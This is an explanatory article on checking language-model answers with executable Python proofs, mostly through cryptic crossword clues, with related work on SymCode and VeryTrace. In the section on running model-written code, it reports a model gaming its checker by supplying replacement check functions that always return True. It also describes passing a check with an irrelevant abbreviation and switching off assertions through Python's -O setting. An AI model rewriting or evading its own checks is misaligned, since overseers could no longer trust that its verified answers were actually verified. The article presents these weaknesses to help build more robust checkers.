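# Checking language model answers with executable proofs: assertions, hints and limits on rewriting

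## What it means to justify an answer with runnable code

An executable proof is a short computer program that a language model writes to justify an answer it has already chosen. Each step is an assertion, a line of code that states a claim and raises an error if the claim is false. Another program, the checker, evaluates the assertions and returns either a pass or a list of failures, which the model can use to improve the proof. The aim is to produce an explanation that a machine can test, at least in part, whereas a person has to judge an ordinary written explanation.

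Written explanations from language models need checking. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which models guessed the right answer to a quantitative question but supported it with an incorrect proof. Such errors are hard to spot without a human reader and become more frequent as the problems get harder.

### The CAMERA clue

The most detailed example of the method comes from British cryptic crosswords. The clue "arrived with an artist, to get optical device (6)" has the answer CAMERA, and the 6 is the number of letters. A cryptic clue normally has two parts, a definition and wordplay. The definition, here "optical device", would work as a clue in an ordinary crossword. The wordplay, here "arrived with an artist", gives instructions for building the same word from pieces. CAME means "arrived", RA (Royal Academician) is a standard abbreviation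 for an artist, and together they spell CAMERA. The words "to get" only link the two parts. Nothing marks where one part ends and the other begins, and the whole sentence suggests a scene that has little to do with the answer.

Such clues suit the study of justification because their two parts lead independently to the same word. Someone who thinks of CAMERA from "optical device" alone has a guess, which gains separate support once the wordplay yields the same six letters. Solvers rely on that support because the grid gives them less help than an American one would. In a standard *Times* grid, 40% to 50% of the letters in each answer have no crossing word to test them, according to *Darmok* (Chatterjee, 2026).

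Martin Andrews and Sam Witteveen, of the Singapore company Red Dragon AI, have models write these explanations in Python, a common programming language. The program for CAMERA, which they use as an opening example in *Proving that Cryptic Crossword Clue Answers are Correct* (2024), comes down to four assertions:

| Line | What it tests |
|---|---|
| `assert is_synonym("arrived", "CAME")` | whether CAME can mean "arrived" |
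| `assert is_abbreviation("artist", "RA")` | whether RA can stand for "artist" |
| `assert "CAME" + "RA" == "CAMERA"` | whether the two pieces spell the answer |
| `assert is_synonym("optical device", "CAMERA", pattern='6')` | whether a camera is an optical device |

A Python `assert` statement raises an error if its condition is false. Otherwise, the program moves on to the next line. The first line calls `is_synonym`, which is a check function, an outside tool that an assertion calls. The second line calls a different check function. The third line needs no outside tool, because Python can join the two pieces of text with `+` and compare the result with CAMERA using `==`. These three lines check the wordplay. The last line checks the definition, and `pattern='6'` adds the requirement of six letters.

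Solving the puzzles is no longer hard for the best AI systems. On October 10, 2026, Chatterjee's system Darmok entered the *Times* Crossword Championship, got all 210 clues right and finished each round faster than every human competitor. Chatterjee then tested general-purpose models on their own, and one of them, gpt-6-astra, filled the same seven grids perfectly in all 21 attempts. Crosswords are still useful for studying how to check answers because each clue has one agreed answer and a reason for it that people can write down.

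### From a guess to a pass

In practice, the system must find both the answer CAMERA and its explanation. In *A Reasoning-Based Approach to Cryptic Crossword Clue Solving*, Andrews and Witteveen (2025) first have one language model propose 20 candidate answers to a clue. For each distinct candidate, another model writes ten informal explanations, each guessing where the definition lies and how the wordplay works. A good explanation for CAMERA would be "CAME (arrived) + RA (artist, short form)". Andrews and Witteveen put the answer before the reasoning because they had seen GPT-4 fixate on an early idea and on the misleading surface sense of a clue. Proposing 20 candidates forces the system to start afresh each time.

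Another model, the formaliser, translates each informal explanation into an executable proof. This should take little ingenuity, since the explanation already contains the steps. The checker then evaluates the assertions.

Suppose the formaliser copies one word too many and writes `is_abbreviation("an artist", "RA")`. The assertion fails because the list of abbreviations has an entry for "artist" but not for "an artist". Andrews and Witteveen print the error message for this mistake. It reports that the phrase has no valid abbreviation and adds a hint, which is extra text about what would have been true or nearly true. The hint here is that RA is an abbreviation for artist, artillery, Royal Artillery, gunners and painter. The formaliser receives the messages with an instruction to fix every problem and return the whole program, and this new version is a rewrite. In this case the rewrite only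 drops the "an", and the proof passes.

The system stops rewriting an explanation when it passes or reaches the rewrite limit, the maximum number of rewrites the designer allows. Andrews and Witteveen set this limit at two in 2025, which gives three attempts counting the first draft; their 2024 paper allowed up to five. If no explanation for any candidate passes, the system returns the candidate that came up most often among the original 20. An answer may therefore have no proof behind it, and anyone using the output needs to know whether it does.

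Researchers use much the same loop outside crosswords. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models try to prove that a stated relation holds between two computer programs. The automated logic solver cvc5 checks for steps that do not hold, and the model then uses the failed steps to revise its entire proof.

A program that justifies CAMERA starts from CAMERA, and a fluent enough model might be able to justify any answer, so a pass counts in an answer's favour only if wrong answers tend to fail. Andrews and Witteveen explicitly assume that a right answer should lead to wordplay that makes sense, and a wrong one to wordplay that no program can verify. In their example, "wader woman has on (5)", the right answer is HERON, explained as HER ("woman") plus ON. The most frequent candidate was EGRET, another wading bird, for which the model gave explanations such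 as EG for "woman has" and RET for "on".

The EGRET explanation is absurd to a human reader, but the probabilities assigned by the model that wrote it are a poor guide to this. Andrews and Witteveen ranked explanations by the probability the generating model assigned to them and found that simply worded but entirely fictitious wordplay scored quite well. On their test sample, this ranking picked the right answer for 20.5% of clues, compared with 25.5% for taking the most common candidate. That is a fairly strong reason to use a test outside the model. How well the outside test separates right answers from wrong ones has to be measured and can't be inferred from the assumption alone.

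### Computing, justifying and proving

People attach code to a language model's reasoning for at least three purposes, and it is easy to assume that code written for one purpose provides the guarantees of another.

The most familiar purpose is to compute an answer. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The model writes a program that adds 5 to 2 times 3, without stating the answer, and Python runs it and gets 11. This protects against calculation errors. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the method solved 72.0% of questions, against 65.6% when the same model reasoned in prose. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits, accuracy fell to under 25% with prose reasoning but stayed above 60% with programs.

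The method still missed 28% of ordinary questions, and most of those errors are presumably in the programs, since Python does the sums correctly. Another of Gao and colleagues' examples shows how such an error could arise. Asked how many vegetables there are in a list that also includes chairs, tables and three fridges, the model writes out the vegetables with their quantities, and Python adds them up to 7. If the model had listed the fridges too, Python would have returned 10. Running a program guarantees that its result is computed correctly, but not that the model wrote the right program for the question.

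The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a method called Chain of Code, which executes the code it can and has a language model imitate the interpreter for the rest.

At the other extreme is formal proof in a system such as Lean or Isabelle. Here a person or a model writes a mathematical statement in a precise language, and every step of the proof has to get past the kernel, a core program that implements the rules of logic. Jiang and colleagues use the statement that 10*a* ≤ 28*a*² + 1 for every real number *a*. The proof starts from the fact that a square is never negative:

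(*a* − 5/28)² ≥ 0

Multiplying out, and then multiplying by 28, gives

28*a*² − 10*a* + 25/28 ≥ 0

and since 25/28 is less than 1, the statement follows. Once Isabelle accepts such a proof, the statement holds for all the infinitely many values of *a*, and it does not matter whether a mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote the steps. Isabelle does have keywords, `sorry` and `oops`, that let an author leave a proof unfinished, and Jiang and colleagues count any proof containing them as invalid.

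According to *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), this arrangement is attractive because the argument for correctness does not depend on the language model, but it requires that someone can formally validate whatever the model contributes. For many practical questions, such as whether outside software is safe to use, nobody has a suitable verifier.

Even a formal proof guarantees only the statement as written. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which asks models to repair real software and prove the repair correct, describes a case in which a model had to specify how some code should treat invalid dates. The model's specification lumped together the two ways a date could be invalid, which *SWE-Proof* treats as a misreading of the intended fix. The specification also had a misplaced equals sign, so the verifier could not translate it and no proof was attempted. If the model had corrected only the equals sign,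 a machine might well have proved the specification even though it still described the wrong behavior.

Justifying an answer with assertions falls between these two. As in formal proof, the claim comes first and the program either passes or fails. But most of the claims are about the world or the English language, and no kernel contains the rules for those. A pass guarantees that every assertion came out true according to the tools that tested it, so it matters which tools those are.

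The lines in a proof of CAMERA differ greatly in how certain they are. The line that joins CAME to RA is exact, and as certain as anything in Lean. The abbreviation test looks the pair up in a list. The synonym test checks a thesaurus, then a collection of ordinary crossword answers, and if neither has the pair, it uses a language model's judgment. A proof that passes might therefore contain one step of pure logic, one that relies on a list, and two that rely on a model's judgment. It also isn't obvious how strict the synonym test should be. In one real clue "damaged" defines UNDERMINED, which is a loose match, and a test lenient enough to accept it will also accept some false pairs.

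Chatterjee found a different weakness when auditing the open-source checker. The clue was "Soldiers occupy a position around river (4)", with the answer EBRO, and a model was writing a proof for the wrong river, ERNE. It asserted that NE is an abbreviation for "position", and the assertion failed. The error message listed the accepted meanings of NE, including north-east, so in the rewrite the model asserted that NE is an abbreviation for "North-East". This is true but irrelevant, since "North-East" appears nowhere in the clue. The assertion passed because `is_abbreviation` checks only that two pieces of text appear together in a list. The proof still failed on another check, so ERNE was not accepted.

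A check is not relevant just because it runs as code. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026), which builds sets of Python checks for language model outputs, includes one for competition mathematics that rejects a solution if the phrase "already tried" occurs five or more times. The code will always count the phrase correctly, but the count is at best a rough sign of whether the mathematics is correct.

### Where the method comes from

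Most of the parts existed before anyone applied them to crosswords. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, which turned informal mathematical proofs into formal ones, and *PAL*, which handed calculation to Python, both appeared in late 2022. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had a model run its own code, study the results and try again until the feedback indicated that the code was correct or the model reached a maximum number of turns. In *Code Generation with AlphaCodium*, Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman (2024) built a similar cycle around tests and error messages, which raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of competitive programming problems from 19% to 44%. Andrews and Witteveen credit all four papers. They presented their checker at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, described a further version in *Generating Code to Verify Cryptic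 Crossword Reasoning* at a workshop of another conference, ICLR, in 2025, and published the full system at ICML later that year.

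## Writing the proof: claims a program can check

The proof for CAMERA needs only synonyms, an abbreviation and a join. Most cryptic clues also contain instructions for changing letters, and a proof has to justify those too. In "research done, primarily on most of magical beings (5)", the answer is DELVE and the definition is "research". The rest of the clue builds the word from D, the first letter of "done", and ELVE, which is most of ELVES. Crossword enthusiasts write this as "D[one] (primarily) ELVE[s] (magical beings, most of)", with the discarded letters in square brackets.

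A person can follow that line, but a program can't test it as it stands because it combines several claims. The second half alone contains three: that elves are magical beings, that "most of" can be an instruction to drop the last letter, and that ELVES without its last letter is ELVE. A reasonable rule is to keep splitting until a single tool can check each claim. For crosswords, this mostly means separating claims about what a phrase means from claims about what happens to the letters.

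### Five functions and nine actions

Andrews and Witteveen give the formaliser five check functions:

| Function | Claim it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `is_synonym` | a word can mean a phrase, and optionally has the right length | `is_synonym("magical beings", "ELVES")` |
| `is_abbreviation` | some letters are a short form of a phrase | `is_abbreviation("politician", "MP")` |
| `action_type` | a phrase can signal a given action | `action_type("primarily", Action.INITIALS)` |
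| `is_anagram` | one set of letters rearranges into another | `is_anagram("MEDICAL", "DECIMAL")` |
| `is_homophone` | two words sound alike | `is_homophone("PAIR", "PARE")` |

The third function handles indicators, the solvers' term for words such as "primarily" that signal an operation on nearby letters. The formaliser must choose the operation from a fixed list of nine. Most of the examples below come from clues in Andrews and Witteveen.

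| Action | Indicator | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `ANAGRAM` | "shredded" | CORSET becomes ESCORT |
| `REMOVE_FIRST` | "decapitated" | BONCE (slang for head) becomes ONCE |
| `REMOVE_LAST` | "most of" | ELVES becomes ELVE |
| `INITIALS` | "primarily" | DONE becomes D |
| `REVERSE` | "returned" | LAGER becomes REGAL |
| `GOES_INSIDE` | "in" | O in VICE gives VOICE |
| `GOES_OUTSIDE` | "bags" | SUET around PERMARK gives SUPERMARKET |
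| `SUBSTRING` | "hides" | "found ermine, deer" contains UNDERMINED |
| `HOMOPHONE` | "we hear" | PAIR becomes PARE |

Some clues need no action. "Not seeing window covering (5)" defines BLIND twice, so two calls to `is_synonym` cover it. Others need an action that isn't on the list. Andrews and Witteveen's training example for EVITABLE, "musical and ballet, oddly, that can be avoided", joins EVITA to the alternate letters of BALLET. Python can extract those letters with `"BALLET"[::2]`, which gives BLE, but none of the nine actions means "take every other letter". The formaliser must either leave out the claim about "oddly" or label it with the wrong action. Chatterjee audited the checker and found that it rejects right answers when a clue uses a device outside the list.

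Adding a tenth action, along with the phrases that signal it, would fix this case. Somebody also has to maintain the word lists that the functions use. The project's setup instructions, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *cryptic-crossword-reasoning-verifier* (2025), an entry in an index of open-source software, include commands that add two indicators by hand, including "most of", which the proof of DELVE relies on.

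### The DELVE proof

Andrews and Witteveen write the proof as a Python function called `proof`, which records the answer, the clue and the length and then makes seven assertions, in this order:

| Line | What it claims |
|---|---|
| `assert action_type("primarily", Action.INITIALS)` | "Primarily" can be an instruction to take initial letters. |
| `assert "DONE"[:1] == "D"` | The first character of DONE, which `[:1]` picks out, is D. |
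| `assert is_synonym("magical beings", "ELVES")` | Elves are magical beings. |
| `assert action_type("most of", Action.REMOVE_LAST)` | "Most of" can mean dropping the last letter. |
| `assert "ELVES"[:-1] == "ELVE"` | Everything except the last character of ELVES, which `[:-1]` picks out, is ELVE. |
| `assert "D" + "ELVE" == "DELVE"` | The two pieces join to make the answer. |
| `assert is_synonym("research", "DELVE", pattern='5')` | The answer fits the definition and has five letters. |

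Four of these lines need a tool because Python has no information about what "primarily" or "research" can mean. The other three are string operations, which Python can check exactly. However, the code doesn't connect the first line to the second, and this kind of gap can let a wrong proof pass.

Anagrams could also be checked with string operations, using one line of code to sort the letters of MEDICAL and DECIMAL and compare the results. Andrews and Witteveen provide a function instead because they found that language models have trouble recognizing whether two strings are anagrams. The model only has to claim that they are, and the function compares the letters. The formaliser wrote correct Python for operations such as reversal without help.

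How finely the model splits the claims also affects how much a failure reveals. One of the sample proofs in the prompt, for ONCE, puts two claims on one line:

```python
assert action_type("decapitated", Action.REMOVE_FIRST) and "BONCE"[1:] == "ONCE"
```

If this line fails, the failure alone doesn't show whether the indicator or the spelling was wrong. The DELVE proof has a separate line for each, which seems better.

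### Why Python and not a new language

Andrews and Witteveen kept Python's grammar and added only new functions, although a purpose-built notation for clues might look neater than function calls inside `assert` statements. They did this because they had concluded in preliminary work that Gemini 1.5 Flash, the small Google model they used as the formaliser, could not learn a new notation from fewer than ten examples. It could reliably write valid Python and use functions from descriptions alone.

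This arrangement did not require a very capable model. Andrews and Witteveen gave the same prompt to Gemma2-9B, a smaller open model, and the whole system solved 29.0% of 200 test clues, compared with 32.5% using Gemini. After they trained Gemma2 on 448 valid proofs written by Gemini, the system solved 29.5%. The three results do not clearly differ, because the standard deviation at that sample size is about 3.3 points.

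The finding about new notations is now dated. In *Anka* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote programs in a new language that it had seen only in the prompt, and 99.9% of them were grammatically valid. It solved 95.8% of the tasks in the new language and 91.2% in Python. It did much better in the new language on tasks with several steps (100% against 60%) and somewhat worse on those labeled hard (90% against 100%). A designer starting today could therefore consider a custom notation, though Python already has string operations, a parser and many people who can read it.

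Formal languages for cryptic clues are much older than language models. Andrews and Witteveen cite an attempt from 1979 and a more recent solver by Robin Deits, which uses a hand-written grammar to search for the most probable reading of a clue. That solver handles only fairly simple wordplay, because the number of possible readings grows rapidly as clues get longer. An executable proof avoids the search because it specifies a single reading for the checker to test.

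### The prompt

Andrews and Witteveen build the formaliser's prompt from five parts, in this order:

1. The rules: a short account of how cryptic clues work and how enthusiasts annotate them, with the answer's letters in capitals, their origins in brackets, and marks for anagrams, reversals and removed letters.
2. About 20 explained clues, each with its definition marked in curly braces. They come from websites where enthusiasts post explanations of the daily puzzles.
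3. The function descriptions: the list of actions, plus the name, inputs and purpose of each check function. The model does not see the code inside them.
4. Six worked proofs, including those for ONCE, DECIMAL and SUPERMARKET.
5. The case at hand: the clue, answer, definition and informal explanation, set out as the opening of an unfinished `proof` function, with an instruction to complete it in the same manner.

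Gemini was not very sensitive to the wording, except at the handover in the last part. It took several trials before the model consistently returned a function in the right format.

Chatterjee points out that someone or something must mark the definition in a clue before the checker can start. If the mark is in the wrong place, the formaliser starts from a misreading of the clue.

The worked proofs need checking too. As printed, the proof for SUPERMARKET misspells `is_synonym` as `is_synomym` twice, and it uses an action called `IS_OUTSIDE` when the list has only `GOES_OUTSIDE`. A model that copied these lines would presumably write a proof that fails even when the explanation is sound. Running every worked proof through the checker before adding it to the prompt would catch these errors.

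Newer models may not need all this guidance. Chatterjee tested seven versions of a clue-solving prompt on 463 clues with two models. Removing the solving advice changed accuracy no more than chance would. When Chatterjee also removed the request for an explanation, Gemini 3.1 Pro timed out less often, but the share of its returned answers that were right fell from 98.5% to 90.1%. Chatterjee thinks that having to write an explanation discourages fast guessing. These models were solving clues rather than writing proofs, so the results may not apply to a formaliser, but they suggest cutting the rules before cutting anything that makes the model spell out its reasoning.

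### SymCode: a script as the reasoning

Crossword proofs need special tools because they make claims about English. For many mathematical claims, a general tool already exists. In *SymCode*, Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal (2025) have a model answer a mathematics problem with a single Python script and no surrounding prose. The script uses SymPy, a library for exact algebra that keeps √2 as √2 instead of rounding it to 1.414. Comments in the script explain each step, so the code also serves as the written reasoning.

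The model must declare each unknown and any conditions the problem places on it, such as being a positive whole number. It must then solve the problem, substitute the solutions back into the original equations, discard any that break a condition and print the final answer. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues say the script must include assertions, although the template they print lists these checks without mentioning `assert`. A version called SymCode+ returns any error to the model for correction, with a limit of two or three attempts.

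They tested it on MATH-500 (500 high-school competition problems), OlympiadBench (674 olympiad problems) and 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They deliberately chose small and medium-sized models. Each cell below gives two percentages of problems solved, first by the best of three methods that reason in prose, then by SymCode+.

| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME |
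|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (90B) | 64.4 → 68.8 | 36.8 → 36.8 | 23.3 → 31.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 93.4 → 91.4 | 68.0 → 80.0 | 51.7 → 65.0 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 88.4 → 93.2 | 24.8 → 38.4 | 11.6 → 21.6 |

SymCode's gains are mostly larger on the harder problem sets, but assertions account for little of them. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues tested GPT-5-nano on 60 AIME problems, removing one component of SymCode after another. Without the correction loop, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.7%. Removing the assertions as well lowered it to 58.5%, and then replacing SymPy with ordinary numerical code lowered it to 48.3%. The assertions therefore added about two correct answers, and SymPy's exact algebra added about six.

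One of the printed scripts suggests why. In a triangle with AB = 4, BC = 6 and AC = 8, squares ABQR and BCST are built outward on two of the sides, and the task is to find QT. The script places A at (0, 0) and B at (4, 0), solves two equations for C, constructs the corners Q and T, and correctly gets 2√10. It then asserts that C is 8 from A and 6 from B. SymPy has just used those two conditions to solve for C, so the assertions are almost certain to hold.

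The riskier step is placing T, because the square on BC could go on either side of the line. If the model had reversed the signs and drawn that square inward, QT² would have been 64 instead of 40, the script would have printed 8, and both assertions would still have passed. An assertion that A and T lie on opposite sides of BC would have caught the mistake. It helps to write assertions for the step most likely to be wrong, which is often not the easiest one to test.

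Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues also sorted GPT-5-nano's remaining AIME errors under SymCode by cause. In 56.2% of them the model misread the problem, and in 31.3% it used the SymPy library incorrectly. With the prose method they used for comparison, 41.4% of errors were arithmetic slips and 34.5% were faulty logic. Misreadings are hard for a script to catch because the model bases its assertions on the same misreading.

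### VeryTrace: translating reasoning after the fact

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce that dependence by extracting the problem's conditions separately. One model answers the question step by step in ordinary prose. A second model is given only the question and lists the initial facts, assumptions, constraints and goal. A third uses that list to translate the prose reasoning into a structured language. If the second model were also given the reasoning, it might leave out a rule that the reasoning breaks, so that the reasoning looks consistent.

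The translation has four kinds of step. An ASSUME step takes something from the problem, a COMPUTE step calculates, a DEDUCE step draws an inference and a CONCLUDE step gives the answer. Steps must be as small as possible. "Calculate X and then use it to determine Y", for example, has to become two steps. If a robot stands at [3, 3] and moves one square east, the main parts of the step would look like this:

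```json
{"inference_type": "compute",
 "premises": ["fact_1", "step_2"],
 "compute_expr": "position = [position[0] + 1, position[1]]",
 "updates": {"position": [4, 3]}}
```

Code can repeat the calculation in the expression, and `updates` is the result the model gave. Working out that a robot facing east will face north after turning left is a DEDUCE step, because it depends on what "left" means. A DEDUCE step must name its form of inference, such as "if A then B; A; therefore B", although the language has a catch-all for inferences that fit no other form.

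The verifier then makes four checks, and a trace passes only if all of them succeed:

- *Structure.* Every step has the required parts, and its premises refer only to given facts or earlier steps.
- *Constraints.* Some constraints, such as a square the robot must never enter, have to hold after every step. Others, such as reaching the target, have to hold only at the end.
- *Steps.* Code recalculates each COMPUTE step and compares the result with the claimed update. A language model judges whether each DEDUCE step follows from its premises and whether each ASSUME step fits the problem.
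- *Conclusion.* A language model judges whether the final answer follows from the steps.

If the translator has written a constraint as an expression, such as `position != [2, 3]`, code tests it. Otherwise, that check is also left to a language model. A failed trace goes back to the first model with the faulty steps identified, up to five times.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on the 30 AIME problems of 2025, 300 tasks that involved planning a robot's route across a grid, and CLUTRR, a set of 1,048 questions about family relationships in short stories. The table gives the percentage that Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking solved alone, with Chain-of-Verification, and with VeryTrace. In Chain-of-Verification, the stronger of two rival methods, the model drafts questions to check its own answer. The last column shows how many of the checks on COMPUTE steps could run as code.

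| Task | Alone | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace | Checked by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 80.7% |
| Robot planning | 60.3 | 70.0 | 89.3 | 62.3% to 71.2% |
| CLUTRR | 36.0 | 70.3 | 70.0 | 2.8% |

The planning result is the most convincing. On AIME, VeryTrace solved only one more problem than the rival method. On the family stories, code checked almost nothing, and VeryTrace did no better than a method with no formal language. Weaker models also improved, with Llama 3.3 rising from 8.7% to 36.3% on planning, but the Qwen model translated and judged for them and may account for much of the gain.

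Zhong and colleagues also replaced the mechanical checks on constraints and calculations with a language model's judgment. Success rose from 98% to 99% on small grids, but fell from 91% to 84% on medium-sized grids and from 82% to 77% on large ones. Mechanical checks seem to help most when the reasoning is long. When VeryTrace was tested on its own as a verifier of solutions to school-level word problems, it accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones.

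### What suits the method

A task suits executable proofs when someone can list the kinds of step in advance and find a separate test for each. Crossword clues fit fairly well because their wordplay uses a small set of devices. Route planning also fits because every move has a definite effect and every forbidden square is easy to state. Much of competition mathematics qualifies, but Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues report that SymCode struggles with proofs by induction or contradiction, geometry done without coordinates, and counting arguments that are hard to express in SymPy.

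Sometimes a designer can make more of a task checkable by writing better tools. In the family stories, for example, a function could look up that a mother's brother is an uncle. This would turn many of the inferences into exact checks and leave only the reading of the story to a model. VeryTrace has no such function because Zhong and colleagues wanted one language for every subject. Andrews and Witteveen instead wrote a vocabulary that works only for crosswords. They expect the approach of splitting, formalizing and checking to carry over to other language tasks, but have not tested this.

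The method adds much less when the decisive step is a judgment. For example, the function in `assert is_fair(summary)` could ask a language model whether a summary is fair. The assertion would run like any other, but a pass would be only as reliable as that model's judgment. Crossword definitions often need such a judgment too, but the wordplay provides a separate test.

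## Running the proof and the tools behind each check

The simplest way to check a proof is to run it as an ordinary Python program. However, Python stops at the first assertion that fails, so each attempt reveals only one mistake to the formaliser, even if the proof contains several.

Andrews and Witteveen introduce their 2025 system with the clue "Cut up over politician on the French case (7)". The answer is EXAMPLE, defined by "case". AXE ("cut") turns round to give EXA, because "up" reverses a word that runs down the grid. MP ("politician") and LE ("the" in French) follow. Suppose the formaliser writes this:

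```python
assert is_synonym("cut", "AXE")
assert action_type("up", Action.INITIALS)
assert "AXE"[::-1] == "EXA"
assert is_abbreviation("over politician", "MP")
assert is_synonym("the French", "LE")
assert "EXA" + "MP" == "EXAMPLE"
assert is_synonym("case", "EXAMPLE", pattern='7')
```

Line 2 should use `REVERSE` instead of `INITIALS`, line 4 copies one word too many from the clue, and line 6 leaves out LE. The table shows which lines each method reports, assuming the formaliser corrects every reported mistake and makes no new ones.

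| Attempt | Ordinary execution | Every assertion evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | line 2 | lines 2, 4 and 6 |
| Rewrite 1 | line 4 | pass |
| Rewrite 2 | line 6 | |
| Rewrite 3 | pass | |

With a rewrite limit of two, ordinary execution would reject this right answer, although the explanation behind it was sound from the start.

### Evaluating every assertion

Andrews and Witteveen's checker works from the program's syntax tree, the structured form into which Python converts source code before running it. Each assertion is a separate branch of the tree and contains its own condition. The checker evaluates the conditions one by one and carries on after a failure. Python has a standard module for this, and the Python documentation's *ast* page explains how to turn source code into a tree and a tree back into runnable code. The central loop can be very short:

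```python
for node in proof.body:
    if isinstance(node, ast.Assert):
        condition = ast.unparse(node.test)
        results[condition] = eval(condition, tools)
```

Here `proof.body` is the list of statements in the proof, and `tools` contains the check functions. A checker built this way can also split a condition at `and`, so it could report separately on the two claims that share a line in the proof of ONCE.

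Andrews and Witteveen call their line-by-line evaluation "somewhat novel". They don't report how many clues the system solves without it, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

The four-line loop skips every statement that isn't an assertion, including variable assignments. The real checker had the same flaw. Chatterjee ran it on five clue-answer pairs, using the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash as the formaliser. One clue was "Finally snap in rage, so agitated (2,5)", whose answer, GO SPARE, is an anagram of RAGE, SO and the last letter of SNAP. The model produced this explanation on its first attempt but stored the P in a variable called `p_letter`. The checker skipped that assignment, so the proof failed with an undefined-name error.

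All five pairs failed, including the two with right answers, but the checker reported a failed assertion for only two of the 15 proofs (three attempts for each pair). Eight failed because the checker did not find a `proof` function where it expected one, two because of missing variables, and three because the output was not well-formed Python. A checker should report "could not evaluate" separately from "false", since the two problems need different repairs.

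A checker can fix the missing variables by also evaluating the assignments in order and keeping their values. Mathematical scripts such as SymCode's need this anyway, because each line uses the results of earlier ones. But in Chatterjee's trace, the second attempt to prove ERNE, a wrong answer, failed only because a variable was missing, so a repaired checker would probably have accepted it.

### Running code that a model wrote

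An assertion can contain any Python expression, including one that deletes a file, and `eval` will run it. The usual protection is to run assertions in a separate process with no network access, no permission to change files and a memory limit. Check functions that call a language model may need the network, so they should run outside that process and return only their verdicts.

For crosswords, the checker can be stricter. The syntax tree shows every operation before the proof runs, so the checker can reject anything except text, slices, joins, comparisons and calls to the five check functions. Few legitimate proofs need anything else.

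The checker also has to prevent the proof from replacing its functions. On the third attempt at GO SPARE, Gemini supplied replacement check functions, one of which returned `True` whenever the proposed synonym was "GO SPARE". In Python, a later definition replaces an earlier one with the same name, so assertions that called the replacements would have tested nothing. Chatterjee's run rejected the program only because it did not begin with the `proof` function. It is safer to extract that function, ignore the rest of the file and prevent the proof from redefining the tools.

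Each proof needs a time limit because a loop with no exit never finishes. String operations finish almost instantly, so one second is generous for them. Calls to a language model need a separate, longer limit, and a call that times out should count as "could not evaluate".

Writing the proof usually takes much longer than checking it. Andrews and Witteveen report that each exchange with Gemini 1.5 Flash took about five seconds. In Chatterjee's test, three attempts took between 67 seconds and just over four minutes. The slowest case was a wrong answer, ESTATES, for which the model used its whole output allowance three times without returning a usable proof.

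One Python setting can make every assertion pass. The Python documentation defines `assert expression` as shorthand for this:

```python
if __debug__:
    if not expression: raise AssertionError
```

`__debug__` is normally true. Starting Python with the `-O` ("optimize") option makes it false, and Python then generates no code for assertions. The environment variable `PYTHONOPTIMIZE` has the same effect, according to the help text quoted in the forum thread *Mismatch between assert's semantics and how it's used (-O, -OO, disable)*. Someone could therefore switch off the assertions without changing the checker's code. Even the absurd proof of EGRET, run as ordinary code, would then finish without an error. The loop above is unaffected because it evaluates each condition as a plain expression. A checker that runs whole `assert` statements should first try `assert False` and refuse to continue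 if no error follows.

### What decides each check

The table lists the checks from most to least trustworthy. Andrews and Witteveen publish no error rates for individual functions, so the order is a judgment based on how each function works.

| Check | What decides it | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| String operations | Python | none in the operation itself, though capitals and spaces must match |
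| `is_anagram` | a comparison of letters | none, if the function ignores capitals and spaces |
| `is_abbreviation` | a list | missing entries; entries that don't fit the clue |
| `action_type` | the nearest phrase in lists of indicators | phrases with similar uses but different instructions |
| `is_homophone` | a language model | differences of accent; guesses from spelling |
| `is_synonym` | a thesaurus, then past crossword answers, then a language model | loose matches, in both directions |

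The abbreviation list comes from Deits's earlier solver. A look-up gives the same result every time, and a person can inspect the entry behind it. The main weakness of a look-up is that the list may be incomplete. Andrews and Witteveen measured this for a different list, the dictionary of crossword words they use to filter candidate answers. It is missing 7.0% of the right answers in their test data, so the filter removes those answers before the proof stage.

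The `action_type` function checks an indicator by finding the closest match among known indicators, because setters keep finding new words for "rearrange these letters" and an exact look-up would miss them. The project compares words and phrases using FastText, according to the setup instructions that Ecosyste.ms reproduces. FastText represents each word as a list of numbers (100 in this project), and words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. A new indicator can therefore pass if it resembles a known one. But opposites such as "inside" and "outside" also occur in similar contexts, even though they call for different operations in a clue. Longer phrases can also cause problems. In one of Andrews and Witteveen's examples, the checker accepts "crazy" as a sign of an anagram but rejects "goes crazy".

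The homophone checks rely on a language model, but most of them could be done by looking the words up in a pronouncing dictionary. The dictionary would have to be British, because "caught" and "court" sound alike in London but not in most of the United States.

The synonym test accepts a pair as soon as one of its three sources does. A missing thesaurus entry doesn't show that a claim is false, so the first two sources can only accept a pair or pass it on, and the language model makes every final rejection. Adding sources therefore makes the test more lenient. If the three sources wrongly accepted 1%, 2% and 10% of false pairs, and their errors were independent, the whole test would accept 12.7%. Recording which source accepted each pair would let readers of the proof see which steps relied on the language model.

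### The UNDERMINED clue

A check function makes a false rejection when it fails a true claim and a false acceptance when it passes a false one. For a whole answer, a false rejection means that the answer is right but no proof of it passes, and a false acceptance means that the answer is wrong but a proof of it passes. Andrews and Witteveen name the synonym test as a significant source of false rejections.

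Their example is "Found ermine, deer hides damaged (10)". The answer, UNDERMINED, sits in plain view in "fo*und ermine d*eer", and "hides" tells the solver to look there. Python can confirm this exactly:

```python
assert "UNDERMINED" in "FOUNDERMINEDEER"
```

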